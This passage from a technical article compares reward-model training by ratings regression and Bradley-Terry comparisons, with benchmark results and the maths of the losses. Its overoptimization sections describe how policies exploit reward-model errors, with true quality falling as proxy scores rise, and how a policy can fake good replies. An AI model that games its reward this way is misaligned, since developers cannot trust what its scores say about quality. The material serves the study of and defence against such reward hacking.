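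The filter also removed most of the disagreement that makes the two families of methods give different answers. Suppose five people judge whether the college chatbot should mention the Pell Grant. Four say the reply without it is slightly better, and a student who needs the grant says the reply with it is much better. The filter keeps the three most similar labels, which all favour leaving the grant out, and discards the student's label.

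The researchers trained reward models with four losses. Regression minimizes the squared distance between the score and the rating. The other three use comparisons. If g is the winner's score minus the loser's, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", they are

plain Bradley-Terry loss = −log σ(g),

margin loss = −log σ(g − m),

scaled loss = −m · log σ(g).

The margin loss requires a bigger gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating a pair m times in the data. The table compares the two losses on three predictions.

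| Prediction | Label | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner ahead by 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Winner ahead by 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Loser ahead by 3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The scaled loss lets strong feelings count for more when people disagree. If a share p of labels favour A with average strength m_A, and the rest favour B with average strength m_B, the best-fitting gap is

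log(p · m_A / ((1 − p) · m_B)).

If 80 percent of students slightly prefer the other reply and 20 percent strongly prefer the grant information, the information scores log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 relative to the other reply, compared with −1.39 under the plain loss. But no label can count more than three times as much as another, and Wang and colleagues' filter left few such splits in their models' training data.

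They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open language model, and tested each one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies in which one reply is known to be better. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
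| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best model, which scored 94.1, came from moving the last model's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had moved them.

Regression and the scaled loss scored about the same. A score near 93 on 2,985 pairs has a sampling error of about half a point, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be chance. The researchers also saved several versions of each model and reported whichever did best on RewardBench, which makes every score slightly too high.

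The safety column is the clearest test of a new subject, because the training data contained no unsafe content. Regression beat the plain loss there by 4 points, but the margin loss did as well as regression. The plain loss did best on reasoning, which covers maths and code, so neither family carried over better to every subject.

Ratings and comparisons contained different information. When Wang and colleagues replaced the collected comparisons with ones derived from the ratings, the two-stage model scored 92.9 instead of 93.7, no better than regression alone. When they put back some of the labels they had filtered out, it scored between 92.3 and 92.7. They didn't repeat the experiment with noisier ratings, so we can't tell from it which family handles disagreement better.

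The two kinds of score also suit different uses. The regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, and a 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, so a developer can filter training data by keeping every reply that scores above 3. The best Bradley-Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which can only be compared with the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

### Forty smaller models

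Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two sets of labels to train 40 smaller language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. The result looks far more decisive, with regression doing better on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, by about 13 points on average.

The researchers' figures don't fit well with their claim that the gap was much smaller for stronger models. They suggest this pattern explains why Wang and colleagues found hardly any gap at 70 billion parameters. But the gap was 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.8 for Gemma-2-9B, two of the strongest models. It was largest, at 28.2 points, for the biggest model they tested, and close to zero for several of the smallest.

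The two methods also learned from very different amounts of data. Regression made two passes over about 20,000 replies, each with five ratings. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs and learned only which reply annotators preferred. The comparison data excluded pairs that annotators couldn't choose between, because it had no way to record a tie, but the regression data kept the ratings of those replies. The researchers combined the five ratings into one score using the weights that best predicted a held-out set of comparisons, so regression also used some comparison data.

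Many of the Bradley-Terry models also barely learned. One based on Mistral-7B scored 54.5, where guessing would score 50. The researchers report much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss. The study is good evidence that regression is easier to get working with a few thousand labelled pairs and a small model, but weaker evidence that ratings carry over better.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B on 40,000 comparisons and, separately, on the same 20,000 rated replies that Ahrabian and colleagues used. The model scored 64.2 on RewardBench when trained on comparisons and 55.8 when trained on ratings, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues had found 61.8 and 64.6 for the same model. The two scores for ratings differ by almost 9 points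 despite the shared data, which is more than the gap between comparisons and ratings in either study. The training recipe evidently matters a great deal at this model size.

### Reward models in 2026

The Bradley-Terry loss is still the usual choice for reward models trained on pairs, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default. Developers have put more effort into improving the data and changing what the network outputs than into replacing the loss.

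Researchers have also needed harder tests, because the best models were ranking well over 90 percent of RewardBench's pairs correctly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, mostly questions from real chatbot users that no earlier test had included. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model in mid-2025, Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1. It scored 98.4 percent on the subset that tests staying on topic, but only 66.3 percent on the one that tests following precise instructions.

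One subset of the benchmark also tests the distances between scores. Its questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", have several right answers. A model does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is bigger than the gaps among the right ones. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2 on this subset, while LMUnit, a language model used as a judge, scored 90.6 despite a lower overall average. So the model that ranks answers best doesn't necessarily space its scores best. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the benchmark but leaves out this subset because it doesn't fit a test in which judges pick one best reply.

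Some newer reward models predict a spread of ratings instead of a single score. The method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) resembles the categorical version of distributional preference learning. A language model reads a reply, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become the probabilities of nine possible ratings. If p_A(s) is the probability that reply A gets rating s, then

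P(A over B) = Σ p_A(s) · (total probability that B gets a rating below s),

where the sum runs over the nine ratings. If A gets an 8 with probability 0.8 and a 4 otherwise, and B always gets a 6, the model predicts that A wins 80 percent of the time. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices that people made.

The formula depends only on which of two ratings is higher, so the comparisons provide information about the order of the nine ratings but not their spacing. Changing the top rating from 9 to 1,000 would not affect the formula's result, but it would greatly change the final reward, which is the average rating. The spacing is a convention, reinforced by what the language model already associates with the digits.

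To anchor the ratings, the researchers labelled replies as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to put most of the probability on 7 to 9 for good replies, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. These labels are in effect three-point ratings, so the method combines the two families.

With the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The advantage was smaller against a version of Bradley-Terry that also used a margin. On a test of role-playing replies, plain Bradley-Terry scored 66.3, the margin version 67.9, the ordinal model 68.1, and the ordinal model with quality labels 70.2. On general benchmarks, where an AI had supplied most of the quality labels, the labels helped on some tests and hurt on others. They also reduced the average difference between how sure the model was and how often it was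 right from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

### Ranking well and being safe to optimize

All these benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks replies correctly. A developer who trains a language model to score highly on the reward model needs to know more than this, because training pushes the language model towards the replies that the reward model overrates most.

Suppose a reward model ranks replies perfectly, except that it gives the top score to one worthless kind, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the language model's replies. In a test on random pairs, the reward model would be right about 99.8 percent of the time. But if the developer generates 16 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, that reply will be worthless 1.6 percent of the time. This rises to 63 percent with 1,000 replies and more than 99 percent with 5,000.

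Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model chooses from a small number of replies. Malik and colleagues had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 replies on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. A model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies it chose.

These scores predict the results of full training much less well. When Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models in reinforcement learning with PPO, very low scores tended to go with poor results, but models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. It mattered more whether the reward model and the language model had started from the same base model. If they hadn't, even a top-scoring reward model often failed to help. Results also dropped sharply when a reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning.

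Other studies have found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The language model trained with the first kept improving, while the one trained with the second collapsed even though its reward was still rising. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rankings match those from full training more closely than two rival tests' rankings do, but the rank correlation is still only 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match.

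### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows with optimization. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they had a large reward model compare 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those comparisons. They then optimized against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one, whose score they treated as the truth.

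The true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model's replies and the original model's. For choosing the best of n replies, the true gain followed

gain = d · (α − β · d),

and for reinforcement learning it followed d · (α − β · log d). The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the best d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 replies. The gain there is 1.25, and it falls to 1.16 if the developer chooses from 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula from experiments with up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted what happened with 60,000.

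Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and their variances are V and E. The expected true quality of a reply that scores x above average is then x · V/(V + E) above average. If V and E are equal, the developer gets half the predicted gain, but higher-scoring replies are still better on average. For true quality to fall as scores rise, the errors must be of another kind, such as rare but very large mistakes. The same argument applies to scores fitted to ratings and to comparisons.

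Overoptimization also occurs in methods like DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how far a given number of comparisons lets a developer go. In their model, the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain can't exceed

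s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. A developer should therefore let K grow with log M and no faster. More data helps only slowly. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 38 percent. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in results.

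The proof depends only on the number of labelled replies, not on the labels being comparisons, so the same kind of ceiling would apply to perfect ratings. Aouad and colleagues show that well-chosen comparisons can get within a factor of about 1.4 of their ceiling when M and K are large, so ratings can't have a big advantage in this model. But the model assumes that labels give no information about the quality of unlabelled replies, which a reward model has to predict.

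### Do the two families fail differently?

We can't tell from these experiments which family of methods is safer to optimize, because every reward model in them learned from comparisons. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, a single reward model also provided all the labels, so by design there was one utility function and no disagreement between labelers.

Zhang and colleagues trained one network with two outputs, a Bradley-Terry score fitted to comparisons and a set of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, fitted by regression. When they used PPO to optimize Gemma-2B against an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the true score, which came from a larger reward model, rose and then fell. It kept rising when they optimized against the joint model, even when they used only the Bradley-Terry output. Their explanation is that it is harder to fake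 a good reply when the reply has to do well on several qualities.

Adding ratings to comparisons can make a score safer to optimize, but Zhang and colleagues' main experiments didn't optimize against ratings alone. The limited evidence suggests that doing so would have worked poorly. When they trained the ratings model and the Bradley-Terry model separately and averaged their scores, the average did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone at choosing the best of many replies to new kinds of prompt. The benefit of joint training may also depend on the base model. With the larger Mistral-7B, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no clear overoptimization on new prompts.

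Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with an older one trained only by regression. After PPO, the language model trained with the newer reward model won 58.6 percent of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, while the one trained with the older reward model won 49.3 percent. But the older reward model was built on a weaker base model, and the newer one's training had also started with regression. A fair test would train both kinds of reward model from the same base model on the same replies, then optimize a language model hard against each and have people judge the results.

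### From sure options to gambles

Training maximizes the average score over the replies a model might give (expected utility, in decision theory), but annotators judged only the replies they were shown. The scores suit this purpose only if they also predict which gambles over replies people would choose.

Methods from the two families can rank replies in the same order but make opposite predictions about a choice that involves a gamble. Suppose replies A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 4, 1 and 0, and average ratings of 5, 4 and 2. A person can choose either B for certain or a fair coin toss between A and C. The toss has an average Bradley-Terry score of 2, compared with 1 for B, so the Bradley-Terry scores predict that she will take the toss. Its average rating is 3.5, compared with 4 for B, so the ratings predict that she will choose B.

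A few hundred questions like this would show which scores carry over better, but no one seems to have published such a test on a language model's replies yet.

We also can't determine from theory how well each method carries over to new cases, because the randomness in people's choices may be unrelated to their attitude to risk, and their ratings may not rise in proportion to utility.

A sure option can bias people's answers, so instead of asking them to choose between B for certain and a 50 percent chance of A (with C otherwise), it would be better to offer a 50 percent chance of B or a 25 percent chance of A, again with C otherwise. Expected utility theory requires the same preference between A and B in both choices.

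The closest evidence is Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, in which stated prices predicted people's choices between whole models better than comparisons did. But the annotators had read every reply on which the models differed, so they had no uncertainty about what they would get from each model.
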